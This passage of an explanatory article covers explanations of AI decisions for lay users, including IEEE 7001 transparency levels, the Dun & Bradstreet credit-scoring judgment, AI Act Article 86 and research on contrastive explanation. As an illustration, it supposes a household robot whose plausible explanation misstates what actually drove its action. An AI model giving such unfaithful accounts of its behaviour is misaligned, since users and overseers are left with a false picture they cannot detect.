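# How AI systems explain themselves to ordinary users, on request and unprompted

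## What is an explanation on request, and who asks for one?

AI systems make or help make many decisions that affect people without technical training, and those people sometimes ask why. An explanation here is an answer that tells them, in terms they can follow, why a system did a particular thing or reached a particular result. Computer scientists, roboticists, psychologists and lawyers have all worked on what such an answer should contain. It may come from the system itself, as when a robot speaks a sentence, or from the company that runs the system.

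Two cases show how far apart a technical answer and an ordinary answer can lie. In one, the owner of a household robot tells it to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot passes the table, goes to the dishwasher and opens the door. The owner expected it to start with the cups, and asks why it did that. (Researchers have used kitchen scenes of this kind in a survey on when people want explanations.)

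An engineer could answer from the robot's data log. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft standard on transparency, under which a log for accident investigators should hold a time-stamped record of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs. At higher levels, the log should also include the robot's main decisions and the reasons for them. If a neural network chose the action, a complete technical answer would also include the network's weights, which are the numbers, often many millions, that turn an input into an output. The owner could not use any of this. An ordinary answer might be that the door was shut and the robot cannot open it with cups in its gripper.

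The other case is real, and the facts come from the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The contract would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet, according to which she was not creditworthy enough. When CK's dispute with the firm reached a court in Vienna, an expert whom the court had appointed drew up the minimum that the firm ought to tell her:

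- the personal data that went into each factor of the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check all this, the expert wanted the firm to also list the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and the six months after hers. An ordinary answer would be much shorter, giving only the details that counted against her and what would have had to be different for the operator to accept her.

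### The basic terms

Both the robot's owner and CK are lay users. A lay user is someone who uses a system, or is affected by its results, without technical knowledge of how it works. The definition has to include people who are only affected by the results because CK never used the scoring program and may not have known it existed until the operator turned her down.

An explanation on request is one the system gives because the user asked for it. An unprompted explanation is one the system offers without being asked, as when the robot crossing the kitchen announces that it will open the dishwasher first. In CK's case, people at a company had to answer on the system's behalf, which changes who is responsible for the answer but not what a good answer would contain.

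A good answer improves the owner's mental model, the picture of how the system works that a user relies on to predict what it will do. Before asking, the owner may have thought the robot had misheard the command. Afterwards, the owner can expect it to go to the door first whenever the door is shut, and can leave the door open to save time. CK, by contrast, wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and whether she can do anything about it, and has less use for predictions about the scoring program.

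Explanations for scores like hers commonly take one of two forms. A feature attribution lists the inputs to a prediction, with a number for how much each raised or lowered it. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. Suppose a score adds up points for age, address and payment record, and the operator accepts anyone with at least 60 points. A customer gets 25 points for age, 10 for address and 15 for payment record, a total of 50, so the operator refuses her. The average customer gets 20, 25 and 20, a total of 65. Relative to that average, her feature attribution is +5 for age, −15 for address and −5 for payment record. A counterfactual explanation would be that the operator would have accepted her if her address had been worth 20 points and nothing else had changed.

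The attribution depends on which group of customers is used for comparison, and the same 50 points would break down differently against another group. There is also usually more than one true counterfactual. In the example, a payment record worth 25 points instead of 15 would also have brought the customer to 60, and she may find it easier to improve that record than to move house. Whoever writes the explanation chooses which counterfactual to mention. The choice matters because someone who asks "why" normally has an alternative in mind, called the contrast case. CK was asking why the operator refused her rather than accepted her.

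An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the system's behaviour, and plausible if a listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The robot's answer about the shut door is plausible. But it would be unfaithful if the manufacturer had programmed the robot always to open the dishwasher first, whatever it is carrying and even if the door is already open. The owner could not detect the error from the answer's wording, and leaving the door open to save time would not save any.

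### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has tried to define transparency in a way that assessors can test. Its standard IEEE 7001-2021 applies to autonomous systems in general, including robots and loan-recommendation software. Winfield and colleagues described the standard when it was still a draft called P7001. The drafters distinguished five groups of people with different needs: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 to 5, and each level above 0 is a property that a system can be shown to have or lack.

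Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of the end-user levels for robots, in which level 5 is still empty. In *Mind The Gap*, a study of how designers see the standard, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote the wording for autonomous systems in general from a later draft, dated August 2021. They found no significant differences, for their purposes, between that draft and the published text.

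| Level | Shortened version for robots | Wording for autonomous systems in general |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | A user manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Accessible information, with scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function, with a displayed or spoken answer | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity |
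| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

Level 3 is the one that would help the owner in the kitchen. It is an explanation on request in the strict sense, since the user activates the function and is told about the robot's previous action. Level 4 covers what the robot would do in situations that have not happened yet. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a care robot whose user asks what it would do if she fell down or forgot her medicine, and they expect the answers to help her build a mental model of the robot. Level 5 explanations are adapted to the user's needs and context. Because they are continuous, the user no longer has to ask, which makes them close to unprompted explanations.

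For end users, a higher level does not include the lower ones, so a designer may offer an interactive guide instead of a manual. Not every system needs a "why" function. Winfield and colleagues choose levels 1 and 2 for a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner because it has only a few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. That reasoning would not apply to a robot that loads dishwashers, which takes many different actions in an order its owner cannot always predict.

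The draft standard defines transparency as passing on information "which is honest", which bears on the causes of what the system did, and which the recipient can understand. The information may come from the system or its designers. Winfield and colleagues add that false or deceptive information does not comply. The later wording in Schor and colleagues uses "truthful" instead of "honest". In the terms above, the standard requires explanations to be faithful, not just plausible.

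Anyone can check in a minute whether a robot has a "why did you just do that?" function. It is much less clear how an assessor would establish that its answers are honest, because that would mean comparing them with what went on inside the machine. The drafters saw part of this problem. They debated whether an explanation was preferable to a bare log, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation and can introduce errors or biases. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 were still beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now produce a fluent answer to nearly any "why" question, so the function has become easy to provide, and the requirement that matters most is that the answer be honest.

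Designers had more practical doubts. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build autonomous systems, most of them in Europe, and interviewed 22 of them, in late 2021. Of the 36 who answered the question, 30 agreed that transparency for users is important and 23 that it is difficult to design. Yet only 10 of the 40 said they were likely to provide a level 3 function, and 14 a level 4 function. Each interviewee considered one level, from 1 to 3, for one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices. In one, a loan company wants to explain its credit scoring to applicants, which is more or less CK's situation. Four of the 22 found the level they were shown appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. The sample is small, and the interviews predate both the published standard and today's language models. But the designers'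 complaint still applies, that the levels require an explanation without specifying what goes into it. One designer asked of level 3, "which granularity do you go for?"

*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), says that the detail and language of an explanation should depend on what the recipient already knows. Its list of audiences includes staff who work with an AI system's output and have to pass an explanation on to the person concerned. A shop assistant at CK's phone operator would have been in that position.

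### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In CK's case, which details to give became a legal question. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide that information. The firm had already told her a score and that certain socio-demographic data had gone into it with "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything more.

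In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let CK understand how the score had been produced, and that the firm had broken the law. The ruling became final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected CK's application, saying the firm had done enough. The firm had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK sued again. The Vienna court then appointed its expert and afterwards asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" has to contain.

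The Vienna court also noticed that the information the firm gave CK rated her credit standing as very good, although the operator had received an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. If that is right, her first explanation was short and in plain words but unfaithful, because it described a different calculation from the one that lost her the contract.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that if the Vienna court confirms the discrepancy, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the real result came about and why it differed from the one it had shown her.

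The CJEU based its requirements for the form of an explanation on the purpose of the right. The GDPR allows people to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it, and they cannot properly do either without understanding the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore give them the information in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step in the process meets that condition. Even when the calculation is complicated, the company must explain it well enough for the person to understand which of their data went into it.

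The Court then suggested a way to do this. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible if the firm told her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not call it one. The Court said only that the national judges "could" accept this, so other forms may also be acceptable, and it did not say which of several true counterfactuals a company should pick.

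The expert's list was hard to read, but it would have let CK, or someone she hired, recalculate her score and find out whether the firm was telling the truth. A sentence about what would have changed the result does not let her do that. The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can determine its accuracy, and the CJEU's answer does not include that requirement. CK can inspect the personal data under another part of the same article, but it is harder for her to establish whether the firm has described its procedure correctly.

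A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A general exemption for trade secrets, like the one Austrian law contained, is incompatible with the GDPR. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on an academic blog, welcomed this as a first step but pointed out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how credit agencies weight their data. That seems a fair reading. Under the Court's approach, a lay user is entitled to an explanation she can understand, but if secrecy is in dispute, she depends on the authority or court to find out whether the explanation is true.

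### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act now provides a second right to an explanation, alongside the one in the GDPR. *Article 86* (official consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk) entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

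Both rights depend on a request. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for guidelines under which companies would explain significant automated decisions to consumers without being asked.

It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended clause on dates does not mention it. Going by the wording, the article has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the Omnibus did not change. But it protects people only against systems that count as high-risk, and the rules for classifying those systems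 do not apply until December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in its overview *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

Under the amended Act, operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date must follow its rules only if the design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private firm that keeps an old scoring program unchanged might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, and its customers would have to rely on the GDPR, as CK did.

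## What makes an explanation intelligible to someone without technical training?

The law requires companies to explain decisions intelligibly but leaves open which details to mention. One well-known answer starts from the way people explain things to each other. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings from them for people who build AI systems:

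- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another.
- People select. They expect one or two causes and not a complete list, and cognitive biases influence which ones they choose.
- Probabilities matter less than causes. A statistical relationship rarely satisfies someone who asks why an event happened, unless a cause comes with it.
- Explanations are social. The person explaining fits the answer to what they think the listener already believes.

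Miller complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. A year earlier, in *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) had reviewed the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 on-topic papers, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Four used data from human behaviour in their evaluation. The sample is tiny, and Miller and colleagues present it only as an illustration. But many standard techniques are still hard for lay users to understand. According to *Comparables XAI* (2026), they require skill with graphs, numbers and formal logic because researchers developed them mainly for engineers and data scientists.

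### A refusal with three true explanations

A small example shows why anyone who explains a decision has to select. Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for every £10,000 of income, takes off 3 points for every missed payment and adds 1 point for every year at their current address. It accepts anyone who reaches 6. One applicant earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so the lender refuses her. Any one of these changes would have got her the loan:

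| Change | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 6 − 0 + 2 | 8 |
| An income of £35,000 | 7 − 3 + 2 | 6 |
| Three years at the address | 6 − 3 + 3 | 6 |

Each row gives a true counterfactual explanation that the lender could put in its letter. The lender could also send her the formula, which most people could follow in this case. Real credit models often have many more inputs, and the number of true explanations grows quickly with them because combinations of smaller changes also count.

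### The contrast case

Every event has more causes than anyone would mention, and which of them explain it depends on who is asking. The philosopher Peter Lipton worked out one way to choose among them in *Contrastive Explanation*, a 1990 paper that treats explaining an event as giving its causes. In *Making a Difference*, he gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may blame the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both are right, because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why there is one in India rather than in other countries.

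Under Lipton's difference condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. In his standard example, Smith develops paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he fell ill rather than Jones. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but does not explain the contrast. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed instead that one cite a cause of the event that would not have caused the alternative. Lipton objected that Lewis's test is too permissive, because Smith's syphilis could never have given Jones paresis and so passes even when both men had syphilis.

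Under the difference condition, the row of the table that explains the lender's decision depends on whom the applicant is compared with. A neighbour with the same income and the same two years at her address, but no missed payments, would score 8, so the missed payment explains why the lender accepted the neighbour and not the applicant. A colleague who also missed one payment and moved two years ago, but earns £40,000, would score 7, so the explanation is income. The applicant can also be compared with herself a year later, when a third year at the address will bring her score to 6 if nothing else changes. The explanation is then her time at the address.

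A bare "why did you refuse me?" narrows down the relevant causes much less. Miller reports Lipton's argument that answering "why P rather than not P?" means giving all the causes of P. CK's question has this form unless she had a particular accepted customer in mind. So a company that wants to apply the difference condition must find out or guess whom or what the person is comparing herself with.

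Even a specific comparison may leave several possible explanations. Suppose the applicant has a friend who earns £40,000, has never missed a payment and moved house a year ago. The friend scores 8 + 1 = 9. With the friend's income the applicant would have scored 7, and with the friend's payment record 8, so either difference alone would have been enough. The friend's shorter stay at her address would have lowered the applicant's score to 4. Lipton lists such cases among the questions his model leaves open, and he concedes that real cases seldom if ever involve only one difference.

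Philosophers also disagree about whether every "why" question contains a hidden contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, think that some do not, because someone who is merely curious how a thing came about may want the whole causal chain. But they accept that people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. An applicant who expected to get the loan and was refused would typically ask a question of this kind.

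### The abnormal condition

When the person asking has not named a contrast case, the normal course of events can serve as one. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, built a psychological model on this idea, which they took from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. For example, a train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. If trains normally run on that line at that speed and weight without crashing, people will say that the bent rail caused the accident and treat the speed and weight as background.

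*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) describes an experiment that supports the model. Participants read that Ralph trips over Linda while dancing, that almost everyone else trips over her too, and that he has nearly always done so in the past. In another story with the same pattern of facts, Sally buys something at a supermarket, almost everyone else does too, and she nearly always has in the past. Participants concluded that something was special about Ralph and about Linda, but they found nothing special about Sally or the supermarket. The difference came from what they already knew about how often people buy something when they go to a supermarket and how rarely most dancers keep falling over each other.

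Which condition is abnormal depends on the lender's other applicants. If most of them have clean payment records and move house every few years, the missed payment stands out. If a single missed payment is common but most applicants have lived at the same address for a decade, the applicant's two years at the current address stand out. The lender would have to know this about its applicants before writing the letter. Miller suggests that a system could compare a person with typical cases by default. A system that estimates the risk of glaucoma, an eye disease, could compare a patient with typical people who do not have it. A feature attribution measured against the average customer makes a similar comparison, but it lists every input, including those in which the customer is ordinary.

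### What the applicant can change

The missed payment may stand out most, but the applicant cannot undo it, and she may not be able to get a rise of £5,000. If she plans to stay where she is, waiting a year would be only a small inconvenience. Someone whose lease ends in the spring would rank the options differently.

Methods that generate counterfactual explanations usually search for the smallest change to the inputs. In this case "smallest" is unclear, because pounds, years and payments are different units. Converting them into points does not help much. The extra £5,000 and the extra year are worth one point each, but earning the money may require a new job, while the year only requires waiting. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 crowd workers that compared the usual measures with people's preferences, followed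 by a two-day study in which 41 participants faced realistic credit applications. The results support modelling how hard each change would be for the particular person, rather than how much the inputs change.

In some situations, there is nothing the user can change. In the study for *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people recruited through the researchers' personal contacts ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation for six smart-home scenes. The counterfactuals were short and useful in only some of the scenes, where they gave a specific change that would have resolved the situation.

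The right explanation also depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. Suppose the lender's records wrongly show that she missed a payment. A letter advising her to wait a year would be true and would eventually get her a loan, but she needs to know about the recorded missed payment to discover the error and contest the decision. The Court of Justice based its requirements on the right to contest, so a company that always suggests the change most convenient for the customer could still fail to meet them.

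### The listener

Hilton treats explanation as a kind of conversation and applies four maxims from the philosopher Paul Grice to it. An explainer should say only what is true or likely to be true (quality), give as much information as the listener needs (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear (manner).

Hilton's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals of a booster rocket. "Because it was cold" is true but baffling to someone who has never heard of the seals. An engineer who already knows about the cold learns nothing from it and would rather hear how the seals failed. "Because of the O-rings" breaks the maxim of manner unless the listener knows that name for the seals. Hilton therefore divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out which account is most probably true, then chooses the part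 of it that answers the question at hand. Hilton calls the second stage explanation-tuning.

He also had experimental evidence that people judge truth and relevance separately. In one case, a hammer hit a watch and the watch broke, apparently because of the blow. When participants learned that this was a routine test in a factory, they rated the blow as a less informative, less relevant and worse explanation, but believed it as firmly as before. In a second case, a factory worker with lung cancer blamed his workplace. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that cancer ran in his family, this time they also became less confident that the explanation was true.

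People also adapt their explanations to the particular listener. In *Attribution in conversational context*, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, a youth charged with assault after a school fight. Each participant then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George's character, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tended to cite whatever they thought the other person did not know. More recently, Gerstenberg, Icard and a co-author have based a formal theory of causal explanation on conversation. They derive from it some of the qualities people value in explanations and the influence of norms on what people call a cause.

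The loan applicant presumably knows what she earns and that she missed a payment, but not how the lender scores these things. She would therefore learn more from "A missed payment counts against you as much as £15,000 of income counts for you" than from "You missed a payment." This will often be the case with automated decisions, since the facts are the user's own and only the rule is hidden. In a formal model by Halpern and Pearl, which Miller describes, an explanation may supply facts that the listener lacks or describe how the causes work.

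*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) argues that purely descriptive lists are often not enough for users. Its credit-risk example contrasts a list of what each input contributed with a connected account of why the model predicted a high risk. The connected account reads better, but the lender's formula only adds up points, so a letter that said "your income is low, so you missed a payment" would add a connection that played no part in the decision.

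### Probabilities and simple explanations

Miller's third finding is that a frequency alone makes a poor explanation. He does not claim that the likelihood of an explanation is irrelevant. He imagines a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam and is told that most students got about 50%. It would help to explain why most of them did, and it would help more to explain what went wrong in her own paper. A loan applicant would be just as dissatisfied if she were told in a letter only that the lender refuses 70% of people like her.

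Research on simplicity began with stories such as one about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. Read and Marcus-Newhall found that people preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one that combined too little exercise, glandular fever and a stomach virus. This preference may simply be sound reasoning, since three separate causes together are usually less likely than one. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested this by telling participants how common the diseases were. In some versions of her experiment, a patient was more likely to have two diseases together than the single disease that explained all the symptoms. Miller reports that participants still leaned towards the single disease, although less than people who had no figures, and chose the pair only when it was considerably more likely. The bias shrank when Lombrozo directly stated the probability of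 having both diseases, so some of it may come from the difficulty of combining two probabilities in one's head.

Explanations that give a single cause appeal to people partly because people are poor at weighing them against more complicated ones. Designers can make use of this appeal, but such explanations can also mislead. A loan applicant who hears only about her missed payment may wrongly conclude that the lender refuses everyone who has missed one.

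A simple explanation can still include several details. Leddo and colleagues found that people thought "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" a likelier explanation of his trip to a restaurant than either half alone, although two things together can't be more probable than either one. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), 15 participants compared explanations for loan customers. The shorter version told a customer that she would have been successful even if she had asked for $65,000. The longer version added that this was because she had a fair credit score. Participants chose the longer one as more useful 69% of the time. The figure is rough with so few people, but it fits the view that including a reason justifies a slightly longer explanation.

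### Experiments on understanding

Most of this evidence concerns which explanations people give or like. The evidence on whether explanations improve people's understanding of a system is less consistent.

In a controlled study, Lim, Dey and Avrahami's *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), more than 200 participants saw examples of what a system had done, with different kinds of automatically generated explanation, and were then tested on how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, though participants who received them still performed adequately. This might seem surprising if people think in contrasts. Miller points out that most systems that answer contrastive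 questions explain the alternative without singling out what made the difference, which may account for the result. Another possibility is that a "why not" answer satisfies the person who asked but teaches them less about the system in general.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right*, asked how much detail helps. They distinguished soundness, which means that what an explanation contains is correct, from completeness, which means that it covers all the underlying causes. Participants received song recommendations based on their listening history, with explanations that varied in both respects. Then they had to say why the system had recommended each song, so that the researchers could assess their mental models. Miller summarises the results:

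| Explanation | Effect on participants |
|---|---|
| Sound and complete | The most accurate mental models, but costly to attend to |
| Complete but less sound | Better mental models than soundness alone gave, and apparently worth the effort, but less trust |
| Sound but incomplete | The least popular, with higher costs and more requests for clarification |

This is hard to reconcile with Miller's second finding, because an explanation that gives one or two true causes out of many is sound but incomplete, and people liked that kind least. The task may partly explain this. The research was about users who want to correct a recommender's mistakes, and they need to know most of what it takes into account. Someone who gets one letter about one loan has less use for that much detail. The participants also learned a good deal from explanations that were partly wrong. This shows that better mental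 models don't prove an explanation is faithful, though it doesn't justify giving wrong ones.

A newer experiment is relevant to the form of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares point counterfactuals, which name a single value that would have changed the result, with interval counterfactuals, which give a range. For the applicant, the point version would be "with an income of £35,000 we would have accepted you", and the interval version "with any income of £35,000 or more". People who saw intervals understood the model significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Point counterfactuals brought no significant improvement, although earlier studies had found that they help. A range shows where the threshold lies, which a single value leaves the reader to guess. The type of explanation made no significant difference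 when participants had to imitate the AI's behaviour themselves, so even intervals gave them little they could apply to a new task.

### Doubts about the programme

Selection always leaves something out, and the listener may not notice. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that people who read feature attributions and counterfactual explanations filled the gaps with plausible assumptions. The party who selects may also have something to hide. For example, a lender that doesn't want to discuss why it scores people by address can truthfully cite a missed payment whenever there is one. Grice's maxims describe people who are cooperating, and a company in a dispute with a customer may not be. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better if the aim is to win trust or get people to act in some positive way, but such an explanation would not count as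 transparency under the IEEE standard.

Hilton's two stages partly address this problem. If the explainer first settles what is true and only then chooses what to mention, tailoring the explanation to the listener never justifies saying something false. The explainer could still mislead by leaving out some of the truth, and the better safeguard against that is to make the rest available. A lender can send a short answer and attach the full calculation, much as the expert in Vienna wanted for CK.

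People also differ in what they need from an explanation. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes Margaret, a 72-year-old whose health app tells her to raise something with her doctor. She asks why. The app replies with how often she reported fatigue, her average blood pressure over 14 days and a score of 61% for taking her medicine. She reads this twice, puts the phone down and never mentions it to the doctor. The scene is plausible, though Margaret is a composite character and not a case study. A patient who keeps a blood-pressure diary might want exactly those figures. Some people also want to know about the normal case rather than the abnormal one. Hilton notes that scientists tend to ask why things happen the way they normally do, and a consumer group might likewise ask why the lender gives points for staying at the same address at all. Telling the group that this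 applicant moved recently would not answer that question.

Miller could reply that his fourth finding predicts such differences. The practical difficulty is that someone writing a standard letter can't watch the listener or ask what she meant, as someone explaining face to face can. A conversational system can ask for the contrast case instead of guessing it. It would have to keep asking because, as Mathur and Desai point out, a listener's needs can change during an exchange.

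It is less clear whether findings about how people explain things to each other apply to machines. Miller assumes that a system explaining its own decision can identify the causes with certainty. That is true of the lender's sum, but the developers of a large neural network often cannot say which of its millions of weights mattered, and there may be no short list of causes to select from. People also find bare statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations, yet such a generalisation may be the whole reason a machine-learning model contains a rule. In a dialogue that Miller made up, a program labels a picture as a spider because the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. Similarly, if an applicant kept asking why someone loses points for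 a short stay at an address, a lender with a statistical model would eventually have to say that people who move often have repaid less reliably in the past.

So the findings are best treated as hypotheses to test on each kind of system, and the tests so far give them mixed support. De Graaf and Malle, whom Miller cites, offer a reason to start from them anyway. They argue that because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, people will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour, including beliefs and goals.

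## Should a machine explain its actions by beliefs, goals and reasons?

De Graaf and Malle base their argument on a theory that the psychologist Bertram Malle published in 1999. Earlier theorists had mostly asked whether people trace behaviour to something in the person, such as a lack of competence, or to something outside, such as the weather. Malle objected that people explain what someone does on purpose differently from what happens by accident. They explain unintended behaviour by giving a cause, but they can explain intended behaviour by giving the person's reasons, describing where those reasons came from (their causal history), or mentioning what made the act succeed (an enabling factor).

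| Kind of explanation | About a person | About a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | She dropped the cup because it was wet. | It dropped the cup because its gripper slipped. |
| Reason | She washed the cups because guests were coming. | It opened the dishwasher because it was going to load the cups. |
| Causal history of reasons | She washed the cups because she grew up in a tidy house. | It opened the dishwasher because its manufacturer programmed it to start there. |
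| Enabling factor | She got the stains out because she had soaked the cups overnight. | It got the door open because its gripper has a hook. |

A reason explanation cites the beliefs and goals in light of which someone chose an action. The woman who washed the cups, for example, had her guests in mind, and probably not her childhood. According to Miller, reasons imply that the agent acted on purpose (intentionality), from its own point of view (subjectivity), and in a way that made sense given what it believed and wanted (rationality). Reporting a fault, such as a slipping gripper, implies none of this. Researchers disagree about whether it is a good idea to suggest so much about a robot by giving reasons for its actions.

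A reason explanation doesn't need mental words such as "thought" or "wanted". "Because guests were coming" states what the woman believed without adding "she thought". Researchers call explanations with these words marked and those without them unmarked.

### How people explain robots

People spontaneously explain robots' actions with the same concepts they use for human behaviour, according to Thellman and de Graaf in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. As evidence, they cite a 2019 study in which de Graaf and Malle analysed the explanations people gave for robots' actions. They also cite *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017), which compared a person with a humanoid robot, using 90 participants, eight behaviours and seven types of explanation.

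This doesn't show that people think robots have minds. Someone who complains that a printer doesn't want to print isn't claiming that it has a mind. Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few researchers have set out to study whether people believe robots have minds, and de Graaf and Malle analysed only what people said.

People also use purposes to explain the actions of machines that look nothing like humans. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 54 people watched animated traffic scenes from above and explained what a blue car did. Another 382 people rated the explanations. Half of the writers had been told that the car was self-driving, and half only that it was a car. The raters' judgments of how good and how purposeful the explanations were did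 not differ significantly between the two groups. When writers were asked only to describe the car's actions, 138 of 361 answers still mentioned a purpose, though that count includes ordinary phrases such as waiting for pedestrians to cross.

Raters found an explanation better and more trustworthy the more it seemed to be about the car's goals, and no other feature predicted their ratings as well. But asking writers for the car's purpose did not produce better explanations than asking what had influenced it. Both kinds of explanation scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, which described what would have made the car act differently. Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals, but they tested much simpler systems, such as a program that judged whether someone was over the drink-drive limit. A counterfactual can leave out the car's purpose, as in "If the pedestrians had not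 been crossing, the car would not have stopped", or include it, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have run them over".

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested whether a robot's looks affect the explanations people expect from it. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots: Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper but hardly resembles a person; the humanoid Nao; and Nadine, a lifelike replica of a woman. Each participant read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each one. Kopecka and Such classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose. 64% of the explanations were anthropomorphic for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine.

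The effect of appearance is weak (a rank correlation of 0.18), and Kopecka and Such, who call the study exploratory, did not correct for multiple comparisons. The high figure for even the least humanlike robot is more surprising, but it depends on the definition of "anthropomorphic". "The fridge was empty" counts because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" also counts. A participant could write either sentence without thinking of the robot as having a mind. Only four of the 1,888 coded statements referred to feelings, and only two to a choice between alternatives. People may well have a contrast in mind when they ask why, but these participants almost never expected the robot to state it.

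Participants mentioned sensors and scanning most often for the Toyota robot. The more human a robot looked, the less often they mentioned the user's instructions, perhaps because they saw it less as a tool. The study covers what people expect to hear, which may differ from what they would prefer or find most useful.

### From a goal tree to a sentence

Some programs have beliefs and goals in a limited, literal sense. A belief-desire-intention agent stores its information about the world (beliefs), the results it should bring about (desires, or goals) and the plans it has adopted (intentions), and chooses its actions from them. An engineer who built the kitchen robot this way could arrange its goals in a tree:

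- Load the cups
  - Get the dishwasher ready
    - Open the door (only if it is shut)
    - Pull out the rack
  - Move the cups
    - Pick up the cups
    - Put them in the rack

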